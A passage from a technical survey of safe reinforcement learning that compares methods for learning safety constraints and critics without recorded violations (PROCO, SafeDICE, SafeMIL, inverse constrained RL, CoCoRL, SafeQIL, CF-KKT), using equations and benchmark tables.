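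Because the cost function is strict, these simulations can be very short. At 20 m/s, the car covers 2 metres in a tenth of a second, so one simulated step of that length reaches the barrier only if the car starts within 2 metres of it. If the cost function flags everything within 5 metres of the barrier, the same step reaches a flagged state from up to 7 metres away. The Bellman equation then propagates the cost to earlier states in the recorded approach.

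The risk values follow the same reachability equation as FISOR's, with one change for simulated steps. The target is

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{s'\in\hat T(s,a)}V_h(s')\Big\}$$

where $\hat T(s,a)$ is the set of next states that the networks predict, so the target uses the worst prediction. As before, $h$ is positive for a violation and negative or zero otherwise. PROCO also relabels the recorded states with the strict cost function. The synthetic steps train only the risk values, while the reward critic and the policy learn from recorded steps.

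Xue and colleagues prove that every infeasible state gets a positive risk value if the true next state is always among the predictions, a violation follows within a fixed number of steps, and $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. Since a learned model is rarely that accurate, they also derive a lower bound on the risk value that allows for model error. The error lowers this bound by $\gamma^{t}\,t\,K\delta$, where $t$ is the number of steps to the violation, $\delta$ bounds the model's error at each step, and $K$ measures how strongly the expected violation depends on where the agent ends up. For small $t$, this reduction grows almost in proportion to $t$, so they argue for bringing flagged states closer to the violation.

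### Results without recorded violations

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated safety problems. Twelve of the tasks have a point-shaped robot or a car moving among hazards, and the other five have a robot moving under a speed limit. They took recordings from the DSRL benchmark and removed the unsafe data, keeping only 100 unsafe samples per task to check the cost function. They added PROCO to three existing methods, LSPC, FISOR and CAPS. CAPS chooses among several candidate actions to meet a cost limit.

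| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks within the limit (of 17) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of all data | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 |
| CDT | 0.57 | 7.84 | 1 |
| CCAC | 0.08 | 12.55 | 3 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |

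FISOR met the limit in every task in the comparison by Keswani and colleagues, where it had recorded violations to learn from, but in none of the tasks here. CCAC, which forecasts costs pessimistically, had the highest average cost, although a single running task accounts for nearly half of its total.

The limit allowed a total cost of 10 per episode, and PROCO's policies often earned very little reward while staying within it. FISOR with PROCO met the limit in 15 tasks, but in five of them its reward was 0.03 or less, about the level of the worst recorded run. It did better on running tasks, where it earned a reward of 0.52 with a four-legged robot and had no violations.

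The way the datasets were made probably favours PROCO. Deleting the violations from recordings of reckless behaviour leaves many states from just before an accident, so one simulated step is often enough to reach a dangerous state. A dataset from a careful driver would contain far fewer of these pre-accident states.

Xue and colleagues also prove that, for any recorded state, adding PROCO either leaves the risk value at least as high as before or makes it positive. They conclude that a policy trained with PROCO won't be less safe than one trained without it, but in their own walking task, LSPC's cost rose from 0 to 2.08 with PROCO, and CAPS's from 0.39 to 2.83. The theorem covers estimates of risk, and a policy can behave worse when those estimates change, even if none of them falls. For example, if the critic wrongly classifies a state as lost, the policy may abandon a safe gait to minimise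 a violation that would not have happened.

### Which part does the work

Xue and colleagues removed or changed parts of PROCO, using the version built on FISOR.

| Version | Average reward | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete method | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| No dynamics model, only relabelled recordings | 0.19 | 1.27 |
| Recordings not relabelled | 0.17 | 1.01 |
| No noise in the simulated actions | 0.14 | 0.86 |
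| Cost function not deliberately strict | 0.17 | 1.51 |
| Cost function not checked against data | 0.15 | 1.45 |
| All simulated data used for reward and policy too | 0.05 | 0.58 |

FISOR alone had a cost of 10.70, so relabelling the recordings with the new cost function, a strict rule that a person could have written, accounts for more than nine tenths of the improvement. The dynamics model still matters, because without it only 7 of the 17 tasks stay within the limit.

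The unchecked version also shows how PROCO might perform with no recorded violations. It met the limit in 8 tasks instead of 15. This test may be too pessimistic, since it also drops the check against safe data. The choice of language model mattered less. The average cost was 0.61 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.97 with DeepSeek R1, compared with 0.60 with OpenAI's o4-mini.

Longer simulations made the policy less safe. The average cost rose to 0.87 with two simulated steps instead of one, and to 4.41 with five. Nearly all of that increase came from the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn. In the speed-limited tasks, the cost stayed well below the limit even with five steps.

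### Where the expert's knowledge goes

PROCO doesn't require the expert to cause accidents, but someone still has to know what counts as an accident and describe it in terms of the sensors. Xue and colleagues say that the method can't be used if the observations don't reveal the quantities in the rule. For example, a robot that can't detect liquid can't apply a rule against spilling coffee. Xue and colleagues also exclude tasks based on camera images, because current models can't write sufficiently accurate cost functions for images. If the description omits a hazard, PROCO generates no synthetic violations for it, however accurate the dynamics model is.

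The checks can also be unreliable. Recorded violations only test whether the function catches the kinds of failure already in the data. Whether it is reasonable to require the function to flag 10% to 30% of safe states depends on the dataset as much as on the danger. If a driver always kept at least 40 metres from the barrier, the function would have to flag some of these harmless distances to reach 10%. A fixed distance margin also can't suit every speed, because the car needs 1.6 metres to stop at 5 m/s and 25 metres at 20 m/s.

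The dynamics model has its own extrapolation error, because PROCO uses it to predict the results of actions that nobody took. Starting from recorded states and simulating only one step keeps this error small. As with paired critics, using the worst of five predictions helps only where the networks disagree. If all five networks predict that the car will stop in time, PROCO creates no violation.

### A few runs marked as bad

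In many settings, people can't write down the rule but can point to examples of what they don't want, such as dashcam footage of a crash. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses a small set of complete demonstrations marked as undesirable and a large unlabelled set that mixes good and bad behaviour. The learner gets no rewards and no labels on individual steps.

SafeDICE treats the unlabelled data as a mixture and subtracts the bad part. Let $d^U$, $d^N$ and $d^P$ be the shares of time that the unlabelled, undesirable and desirable behaviour spend on each state-action pair. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled data is undesirable, then

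$$d^U=(1-\alpha)\,d^P+\alpha\,d^N \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^P=\frac{d^U-\alpha\,d^N}{1-\alpha}$$

The fraction $\alpha$ is unknown, so SafeDICE estimates it as the smallest ratio $d^U/d^N$ over all state-action pairs. Suppose the undesirable drivers spend 20% of their time braking early, 50% cruising and 30% running red lights, while the unlabelled data contain 44%, 44% and 12%. The ratios are 2.2, 0.88 and 0.4, so $\alpha=0.4$. Subtracting the undesirable drivers' share from the unlabelled data leaves 60% braking early, 40% cruising and no red lights. The estimate is exact here because good drivers never run red lights. If every bad action also appears in good driving, the estimate of $\alpha$ is too high.

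Jang and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error. Their proof contains a sign mistake, but once corrected, it shows that the error is at most the smallest ratio $d^P/d^N$. In practice, a classifier has to estimate the ratios, and the smallest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low, much as a policy tends to choose actions whose risk is underestimated.

The policy then imitates the unlabelled data, with more weight on the behaviour that remains after the subtraction. The share of runs that violated the constraint in three simulated tasks was:

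| Task | Runs marked as bad | Plain imitation | SafeDICE | COptiDICE with all rewards and costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking | 10 | 22% | 0% | 1% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 80 | 48% | 34% | 6% |
| Four-legged walking | 50 | 38% | 24% | 16% |

Ten marked runs were enough for the walking task, but the method with full labels was clearly safer in the other two tasks. The test also suited SafeDICE, because Jang and colleagues generated the unlabelled data from two kinds of policy, one that obeyed the constraint and one that ignored it.

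Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, argue that real drivers don't divide so neatly into safe and unsafe. Their method accepts unlabelled runs with any level of cost, provided that they perform the task well. It learns a cost between 0 and 1 for every state-action pair, adds up the discounted costs of a run to get $C(\tau)$, and models the probability that an undesirable run $\tau_N$ is costlier than an unlabelled run $\tau_U$ as

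$$\frac{e^{C(\tau_N)}}{e^{C(\tau_N)}+e^{C(\tau_U)}}$$

Training raises this probability for random pairs. Some comparisons are wrong because an unlabelled run can be as bad as a marked one, but the marked runs are worse on average. OSIL then trains a cumulative cost critic on the learned costs. The policy imitates the recorded actions, with a penalty when the critic predicts high cost. The critic is a standard one, but its cost labels are guesses about what the expert disliked.

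In six DSRL tasks, OSIL's policies were about as safe as those of a Constrained Decision Transformer trained with the true rewards and costs. On the same data, SafeDICE did about as well as plain imitation in most tasks. The new data didn't fit SafeDICE's assumption of two kinds of behaviour, so this doesn't refute the earlier results.

### Scoring whole runs

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran) uses multiple instance learning, in which a label belongs to a group of examples instead of a single one, to find the bad steps within marked runs. It compares a group of $K$ undesirable runs with a group of $K$ unlabelled ones. If a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled runs is good, the unlabelled group contains at least one good run with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^K$. With $\alpha=0.1$, this probability rises from 10% for a single run to 81% for a group of 16.

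SafeMIL fits a cost for each step so that the undesirable group of runs has the higher average total cost. The argument for this relies on all undesirable runs being about equally bad. SafeMIL then trains a policy to imitate the unlabelled runs, giving less weight to those with a high estimated cost, so the method needs no critic.

With 50 undesirable and 200 unlabelled runs per task, SafeMIL was the safest method in three speed-limited tasks and one navigation task. In another navigation task, an older method that learns from comparing pairs of runs was safer. Burnwal and colleagues report a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best alternative. That ratio is hard to interpret because they use the cost of a COptiDICE policy as the baseline, and a different baseline would change the ratio.

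OSIL and SafeMIL identify bad steps by what the marked runs have in common. If all the marked crashes happened in the rain, the learned cost may penalise rain. Varied examples and safe runs in the same conditions reduce this risk.

### Generating a better dataset

*OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) changes the data before training a policy. It trains a diffusion model, a network that generates data by gradually removing noise, on recorded trajectories with their rewards and costs. The model then generates trajectories with high reward and low cost, and an existing offline method trains a policy on them. On simulated benchmarks, the resulting policies earned high rewards within the cost limits.

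OASIS needs recordings with cost labels that vary. It suits a dataset with too much reckless or overly timid behaviour. If every recorded cost is 0, a request for low cost doesn't distinguish one trajectory from another, and the fast approach to the barrier still counts as safe.

### Whether more unsafe data make a safer agent

Xue and colleagues tested this by returning some of the unsafe data they had removed. When they returned 10% of it, FISOR's average cost fell from 10.70 to about 7. PROCO's rose slightly, from 0.60 to about 0.75, and kept rising moderately as they returned more. They suggest that the policy, which partly imitates the recorded actions, learned unsafe ones. With all the unsafe data returned, PROCO was still safer than FISOR but received less reward.

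The number of marked examples also matters, much as missing violations do for FISOR. When Burnwal and colleagues reduced the number of undesirable runs in a navigation task from 50 to 5, the performance of OSIL and the methods they compared it with gradually declined. OSIL uses these runs to learn what to avoid and doesn't directly imitate them.

Adding violations to a dataset can improve a safety critic but harm a policy trained by imitation on the same data, because a policy that copies all the data copies the violations too. The designer can choose which of the two trains on the violations. Recovery RL, for example, keeps its staged violations out of the task policy's training data.

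The variety of violations probably matters as well as their number. If an expert stages one kind of crash a thousand times, the critic gets little information about other kinds. When Xue and colleagues drew three different random samples of 10% of the unsafe data, FISOR's average cost stayed between 6.75 and 7.05, and PROCO's between 0.73 and 0.76. But each sample came from the same varied collection of accidents, so these results don't show what happens when the violations are all alike.

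## Inferring the constraint from an expert's safe behaviour

Unlike SafeDICE, OSIL and SafeMIL, which need someone to pick out a few bad runs, inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) needs no labels. The learner gets recordings of an expert who obeys the constraint, along with the reward the expert was trying to earn. It infers the constraint from the rewarding behaviour the expert avoided.

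*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but in the real world a lion occupies it. The simulator contains no lion, so an agent trained there takes the lower bridge. An expert who knows about the lion takes the upper bridge, and a learner can infer from recordings of the expert that the lower bridge is off limits, without knowing why.

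### Three routes

Suppose three routes lead to a goal, with lengths 4, 6 and 9, and the reward is minus the length. The expert takes the route of length 6. An expert who wants reward would have taken the route of length 4 if it were allowed, so that route is probably forbidden. We can't tell whether the route of length 9 is allowed, because the expert would have avoided it either way.

Putting a number on "probably" requires a model of the expert. ICRL borrows one from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. In this maximum-entropy model, better trajectories are exponentially more likely, and forbidden ones have probability zero. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of forbidden state-action pairs, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is

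$$P(\tau\mid\mathcal{C})=\frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}\;\mathbb{1}[\tau\text{ avoids }\mathcal{C}]}{Z_{\mathcal{C}}}$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the total reward and $Z_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the sum of the numerator over all trajectories. The number $\beta$ measures how close the expert is to optimal. At $\beta=0$ the expert picks an allowed route at random, and at a high $\beta$ the expert almost always picks the best one.

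| Forbidden routes | Probability of taking route 6, $\beta=1$ | $\beta=3$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 9 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.9999 |
| 4 and 9 | 1 | 1 |

Forbidding route 4 makes the expert's choice 8 times as likely at $\beta=1$ and about 400 times as likely at $\beta=3$. Also forbidding route 9 raises that likelihood by only 5% at $\beta=1$ and about 0.01% at $\beta=3$.

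The last row is a problem because the likelihood is always highest when the constraint forbids everything the expert didn't do. Scobee and Sastry, who introduced this formulation, therefore looked for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour. They started with nothing forbidden and repeatedly forbade the state-action pair whose removal raised the likelihood most. Their method works only for small, discrete problems with known dynamics.

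### Learning the constraint in a simulator

Anwar and colleagues replace the list of forbidden pairs with a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, whose output is near 1 for allowed pairs and near 0 for forbidden ones. A trajectory's value $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ is the product over its steps, so one forbidden step is enough to rule it out. For $N$ expert trajectories $\tau_i$, the average log-likelihood is

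$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\beta r(\tau_i)+\log\zeta_\theta(\tau_i)\big]-\log\int e^{\beta r(\tau)}\,\zeta_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}g(\tau_i)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[g(\tau)\big]$$

Here $g(\tau)$ is the gradient of $\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that the maximum-entropy model predicts under the current constraint. The sum raises $\zeta$ on the expert's trajectories, and the expectation lowers it on those a reward-seeking agent would follow. The two terms cancel wherever the agent behaves like the expert.

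In the three-route example with $\beta=1$ and no route forbidden at the start, the policy takes routes 4, 6 and 9 with probabilities 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. The gradient with respect to each route's $\log\zeta$ is the expert's frequency minus the policy's, which gives −0.876, +0.882 and −0.006. Training therefore pushes route 4 towards "forbidden" about 150 times as strongly as route 9.

The algorithm alternates between the policy and the constraint:

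1. Train a policy in the simulator to maximise reward within the current constraint.
2. Run the policy in the simulator and record its trajectories.
3. Update $\zeta$ with the gradient, using these trajectories and the expert's.
4. Go back to the first step.

Training and running the policy require a simulator, while updating $\zeta$ requires only stored data. The simulator doesn't have to contain the constraint; the one in the illustration has no lion. Running the same loop on a real robot would be dangerous, because the early policies obey almost no constraint and would head for the lower bridge.

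Training a policy is slow, so Anwar and colleagues update $\zeta$ several times on the same trajectories, reweighting each step by the ratio of the new $\zeta$ to the old one. They stop when the new constraint implies a policy too different from the one that produced the trajectories. They also add a penalty for forbidding things, which counteracts the tendency in the last row of the table.

The method was tested on two simulated robots, a half-cheetah with 18 state dimensions and a four-legged "ant" with 113. Both could earn reward most easily by running backwards, and the hidden constraint forbade going more than three units back. The learned policies matched the expert, as did those from a variant of an existing imitation method, which trains a network to distinguish the expert's steps from the policy's.

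When Anwar and colleagues transferred the ant's constraint to two other robots, a simple point-shaped one and an ant with two disabled legs, only the constraint from ICRL allowed expert-level reward. The imitation method's constraint prevented every violation but left the robots with less reward than an agent that ignored the constraint, probably because it forbade too much.

Anwar and colleagues note that their probability formula holds only when the environment has no randomness, and that they consider only constraints that must never be violated. They leave learning from logs alone to future work, and mention industrial plants as a case where even a simulator is hard to build.

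### From an inferred constraint to a critic's labels

Once $\zeta$ is trained, it can label any recorded step. The simplest rule is

$$c(s,a)=1\ \text{ if }\ \zeta_\theta(s,a)<\tfrac12,\qquad c(s,a)=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

A safety critic can then train on these labels with the same Bellman equation as before, except that each label now applies to a state-action pair.

Almost all of the expert's own steps get the label 0, so the critic must also be trained on steps that break the inferred constraint. The simulated trajectories from the early policies contain many of these, and an old log of mixed behaviour might too.

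The inferred constraint may also cover more than the expert had in mind. An expert who never breaks the rule also never enters an infeasible state, so the recordings can't distinguish forbidden states from states that inevitably lead to a violation. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) makes this point in its title. A backward reachable tube is the set of states from which the agent can no longer avoid failure.

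This is harmless for the critic as long as the machine stays the same, since a violation is unavoidable anyway. But the set depends on the machine. In the earlier car-and-barrier example, a careful driver never enters the infeasible state at 19 m/s, so the learner may forbid it. If better brakes raise the deceleration from 8 to 10 m/s², the car can stop in about 18 of the remaining 20 metres, but the inferred label still marks the state as a violation.

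### When the expert doesn't fit the model

The inference depends on four assumptions: the expert is close to optimal, the learner knows the reward, the expert obeys the constraint, and the constraint binds, meaning it keeps the expert from doing something more rewarding.

If the expert takes route 6 out of habit, or has never heard of route 4, the learner forbids route 4 even though it is allowed. More recordings make this worse, because a hundred habitual trips count as overwhelming evidence of a ban. If the expert were known to be careless, a lower $\beta$ would weaken that evidence. At $\beta=0.1$, one trip makes a ban on route 4 only 1.7 times as likely as no ban. But the recordings don't show whether a consistent choice comes from a constraint or a habit.

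A wrong reward has a similar effect. If route 4 has a toll that the expert values at 3 units of length, it counts as 7 units in total, so route 6 is better. A learner that knows only the lengths infers that route 4 is forbidden, and an agent that follows this constraint will avoid the road even when somebody else pays the toll.

The learner makes the opposite mistake when the expert breaks a rule. Suppose route 6 is closed to traffic and the expert drives along it anyway. Any constraint that forbids the route gives the recorded trip a probability of zero, so the learner has to conclude that the route is allowed. In the exact model, one such trip among thousands is enough to cause this mistake. In a labelled dataset, the trip would instead be a useful example of a violation.

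Finally, suppose the only forbidden route is the one of length 9. The expert takes route 4, as it would without the constraint, so the recordings don't show that the constraint exists. This does no harm until the goal moves and the forbidden route becomes the shortest.

### Demonstrations from several tasks

Changing the goal can also help the learner infer the constraint. If another driver takes the route of length 9 to make a delivery along it, that route is evidently allowed, but if a third driver detours to avoid it, it probably isn't. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of evidence to infer one constraint from experts who pursue different goals in the same environment.

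They set up the problem as a game. Let $J(\pi,f)$ be the expected total of $f$ over an episode under policy $\pi$. For tasks $k=1,\dots,K$ with known rewards $r^k$ and experts $\pi_E^k$, the learner solves

$$\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi^{1},\dots,\pi^{K}}\ \max_{\lambda^{k}\ge0}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J(\pi_E^k,\,r^k-\lambda^k c)-J(\pi^k,\,r^k-\lambda^k c)\Big]$$

One side trains a policy for each task to earn reward without breaking the candidate constraint $c$. The other chooses the $c$ that penalises these policies most relative to the experts. All tasks share the constraint, but each has its own weight $\lambda^k$.

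In one test, a simulated ant had to cross a maze whose walls it could walk through, but it was penalised for doing so. With demonstrations from ten tasks, the learner approximately recovered the walls, and its policies matched the experts' reward and safety. With demonstrations from only one task, it inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the other tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and combining them afterwards also failed. The policies trained in a simulator without the real walls, so the method avoids real violations but still needs a simulator.

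Recovering the constraint exactly requires far more. Kim and colleagues prove that the recordings are enough to identify it, up to scale, if there are as many distinct optimal experts as state-action pairs, no expert's behaviour is a mixture of the others', and the constraint binds for each of them. A grid of 100 cells with four actions would need 400 experts to meet the first condition. They consider exact recovery too strong a goal, because an agent needs to know the constraint only where its tasks would give it a reason to go.

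The safety result for unseen tasks assumes that old and new tasks come at random from the same distribution, that the experts are safe on average, and that every candidate constraint leaves at least one safe policy. With enough tasks, one of the constraints found during training leads to policies that, averaged over new tasks, are nearly as safe and as rewarding as the experts. This doesn't guarantee safety on any particular task, and the user has to pick the right constraint with validation data.

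The number of tasks in the proof grows with

$$\frac{(2T)^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|\mathcal{F}_c|}{\delta}$$

where $T$ is the length of an episode, $\epsilon$ the allowed error in the estimated excess cost, $\delta$ the probability of failure and $|\mathcal{F}_c|$ the number of candidate constraints. For 100 steps and an error of one violating step per episode, the fraction alone is 40,000. Ten tasks were enough in the maze, so the bound is probably very loose.

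Kim and colleagues also relax the assumption that the expert is near-optimal. Their learner only has to match or exceed the expert's safety and reward, which it can do even if it infers the wrong constraint. When they added random noise to the expert's actions in two single-task experiments, the learner didn't recover the true constraint exactly, but its policy earned more reward than the expert and was just as safe.

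### When the rewards are unknown

A log of ordinary driving rarely records where each driver was going or how much of a hurry they were in. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore introduce CoCoRL, a method that assumes only that every demonstrator was safe and does not infer constraints from rewards the expert declined.

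CoCoRL describes a policy by its feature expectations $\mathbf{f}(\pi)$, a list of discounted totals such as time spent too close to another car. It assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights $\phi$ and an unknown limit $\xi$. If two policies are both within the limit, so is any mixture of them, because for $0\le\lambda\le1$

$$\phi^{\top}\big[\lambda\,\mathbf{f}(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{f}(\pi_2)\big]\ \le\ \lambda\xi+(1-\lambda)\xi=\xi$$

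Without finding $\phi$ or $\xi$, the learner can therefore treat any policy as safe if its feature expectations lie in the convex hull of the demonstrators' feature expectations. It then searches this set for the policy with the highest reward on the new task.

The guarantee depends on choosing the right features. Suppose one driver always passes an obstacle a metre to the left, another always passes a metre to the right, and the only feature is average sideways position. An equal mixture of the two drivers has an average position of 0, and so does a policy that drives straight into the obstacle. Hitting an obstacle isn't a weighted sum of average positions, so the assumption fails. If the features record how much time the car spends in each position, the crashing policy falls outside the set.

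CoCoRL is deliberately conservative. If the only demonstration is a trip along route 6, its safe set excludes routes 4 and 9. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set would be safe in general, because for any policy outside it, some constraint allows all the demonstrations but forbids that policy. Kim and colleagues object that such a learner can only repeat what experts have done and may do very badly on a new task. This shortfall in performance disappears with enough demonstrations if each is optimal for its own reward and the new tasks resemble the old ones. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed grows steeply with the number of features.

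### A penalty instead of a constraint

Kim's game and Anwar's algorithm both train a policy under a constraint inside a loop that keeps changing the constraint. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) argue in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is unnecessary. The project page *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* explains that the constrained problem adds a third level of optimisation to the two in inverse reinforcement learning. The constrained problem may therefore be harder to solve than inferring a reward from scratch. For a broad class of constraints, however, it reduces to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

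This is plausible because, in the game for a single task, the constraint appears only in the product $\lambda c$. If every positive multiple of a candidate constraint is also a candidate, the learner can drop $\lambda$ and learn the product directly, as a penalty added to the known reward. Hugessen and colleagues report that their simplified method did at least as well as earlier ones on a range of simulated control tasks, and that it is easier to tune and to extend to offline data.

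Lindner and colleagues had already argued that inverse reinforcement learning can be unsafe. Suppose a bridge is the quicker route, but a lorry may use it on at most half of its trips. The best policy is to use it on exactly half. A reward function can make this policy optimal only if both routes earn the same reward, but then it is also optimal to cross on every trip, which breaks the limit.

A shared penalty also can't fit two tasks that need different values. If the bridge saves 1 minute on one task and 5 on the other, the penalty would have to be exactly 1 for the first and 5 for the second. Kim and colleagues say that plain inverse reinforcement learning on the pooled data is therefore not enough, and they give each task a separate weight.

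These examples rely on a budget. If the lorry may never use the bridge, any penalty above 5 works for both tasks. So the two sides are partly talking about different constraints. Most of these experiments use absolute bans, and for those the simpler method looks reasonable.

A penalty that accounts for a ban in one task may not enforce it in another. A penalty slightly above 2 on route 4 fully explains why an expert prefers route 6, but it won't stop an agent that would save 10 by taking route 4 in a new task. A critic trained on labels avoids this problem because the label marks the route as forbidden without setting the size of a penalty. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also examines whether a classic reward-inference algorithm can handle constraints embedded in the reward.

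### Staying close to the demonstrations

SafeQIL, a method that Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, introduced in February 2026, doesn't infer a constraint at all. It trains a discriminator $\phi(s)$ to estimate the probability that a state comes from the demonstrations, and uses familiarity as a stand-in for safety. A single Q-function then combines reward and safety. Each step counts as

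$$\phi(s)\,r(s,a)+\big(1-\phi(s)\big)\log\phi(s)$$

SafeQIL gives the agent the task reward in familiar states and a penalty in unfamiliar ones. It also caps the value of actions in unfamiliar states at an estimate from the closest demonstrated state, so that a high reward can't make an unknown region look attractive. The published formula for finding the closest state selects the one with the lowest cosine similarity, which is actually the least similar. This is presumably a mistake, so the search is worth checking in any implementation.

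Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 demonstrations per task from a person at a keyboard, then trained each method online in simulation. The table compares SafeQIL with the person, an agent that ignored the constraint, and VICRL, a version of ICRL that estimates a probability distribution over constraints. Each cell gives reward, then cost.

| Task | No constraint | VICRL | SafeQIL | Person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
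| Reach a goal past hazards | 27.5 / 49 | 21.9 / 63 | 5.3 / 34 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within a boundary | 58.8 / 392 | 26.3 / 5 | 27.1 / 29 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons with a car | 19.5 / 299 | −14.1 / 35 | −3.8 / 70 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object with a car | 1.5 / 245 | −9.1 / 56 | −0.6 / 57 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL's cost was also lower on every task than that of Anwar and colleagues' method, which was run with two sets of parameters. But the person never violated a constraint, and no method came close to that on all four tasks. The benefit of the cap is unclear, because without it the average cost in the goal task was slightly lower (29 instead of 34) but varied much more among the three training runs.

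Familiarity is only a rough guide to safety, because the discriminator also penalises places the expert had no reason to visit, such as those on the route of length 9. SafeQIL explores while it trains, so it violates the constraint many times before it learns not to.

### Simulating what the expert turned down

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents CF-KKT, a method that learns a constraint without live exploration or recorded violations. CF-KKT trains a dynamics model on the expert's recordings, then uses the model to look for higher-reward alternatives that the expert didn't take.

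From a recorded state, CF-KKT adds random noise to the expert's next 24 actions and simulates the result. It scores both the altered sequence and the expert's own by adding up the rewards and an estimate of the final state's value. If the altered sequence scores higher, CF-KKT treats it as a violation and trains the constraint network to give it a high value on average. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a sequence must break the constraint somewhere if the expert is optimal and the model and value estimates are exact, because otherwise the expert could have followed it and collected more reward. This generalises the argument about route 4. A simulated trip along route 9 never scores higher than the expert's own actions, so CF-KKT never labels it a violation.

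The other half of the method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the best solution of a constrained problem. Let $\hat c(s,a)\le0$ mean "allowed" and let $\hat f$ be the dynamics model. At each of the expert's steps, CF-KKT asks that

$$\nabla_{s,a}\big[-r(s,a)+\lambda\,\hat c(s,a)+\nu^{\top}\big(\hat f(s,a)-s'\big)\big]=0,\qquad \lambda\ge0,\quad \lambda\,\hat c(s,a)=0$$

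The term with $\nu$ accounts for the dynamics. If a driver travels at exactly the speed limit although going faster would earn more reward, only an active constraint, with $\lambda>0$, can offset the incentive to speed up. Below the limit, $\lambda$ is 0, so the constraint has no effect.

Zhang and colleagues found that neither half of the method works alone. With only the simulated alternatives, the network forbade every step in a separate dataset of mixed behaviour in all five robot tasks. With only the KKT conditions, it allowed too many steps in four of the five. In one task it allowed 99% of the steps, compared with 77% under the true constraint and 68% under the full method.

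The table compares CF-KKT with ICSDICE, an offline method that also learns from a second dataset, which may contain violations. It gives the average number of violating steps per 1,000-step episode. The last column shows results for CF-KKT with a reward function learned from examples instead of the true one.

| Robot and constraint | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | CF-KKT, learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
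| Ant, speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Ant, joint movement | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| Half-cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Walker, speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

The last column shows how much the results depend on knowing the reward. The KKT conditions use the slope of the reward, and a network can predict rewards well while getting their slope wrong. Violations fell again when Zhang and colleagues also trained the network to match the true slope, but doing so requires the true reward function.

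The phrase "without unsafe data" in the title applies only to learning the constraint. The policy was then trained on the mixed dataset, after removing the steps that the constraint network rejected.

Between 92% and 100% of the selected alternative sequences broke the true constraint at some point. This is better than one might expect from a dynamics model trained only on expert behaviour, because the noise is so large that if the expert's action is 0, about 62% of the altered values end up at the limit of what the robot can do. PROCO's policies became less safe with more than one simulated step, but CF-KKT had fewer violations with 24 steps than with 12 or 48. Some constraints take time to break. In the half-cheetah task, none of the selected sequences broke the constraint at the first step, but 83% were breaking it at the last.

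The problem is much easier when an expert can supply the form of the rule. Zhang and colleagues gave the learner a formula with one unknown number, and from a single demonstration it estimated the half-cheetah's position limit of −3 as −2.98. The estimate for the ant was less accurate, at −2.05, probably because its demonstration was further from optimal.

The paper lists several limits of CF-KKT. The method needs a known, differentiable reward and a dynamics model that stays accurate away from the demonstrations, and the weights of its training terms depend on the environment. It also applies the KKT conditions to each step separately, although the exact conditions link neighbouring steps. The exact version was numerically unstable, and in two tasks training broke down completely.

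Zhang and colleagues also compared the KKT half of their method, on a single half-cheetah task, with three online methods, which could gather new data in the environment. The KKT half had fewer violations and more reward than two of the online methods and was about level with the third. They call this comparison a diagnostic, not an evaluation of CF-KKT. The half-cheetah was also a favourable choice. In their offline tests, the KKT half alone separated safe from unsafe states almost perfectly for that robot, but did little better than chance, or worse, on the other four tasks.

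## Labels given by people and the errors they carry

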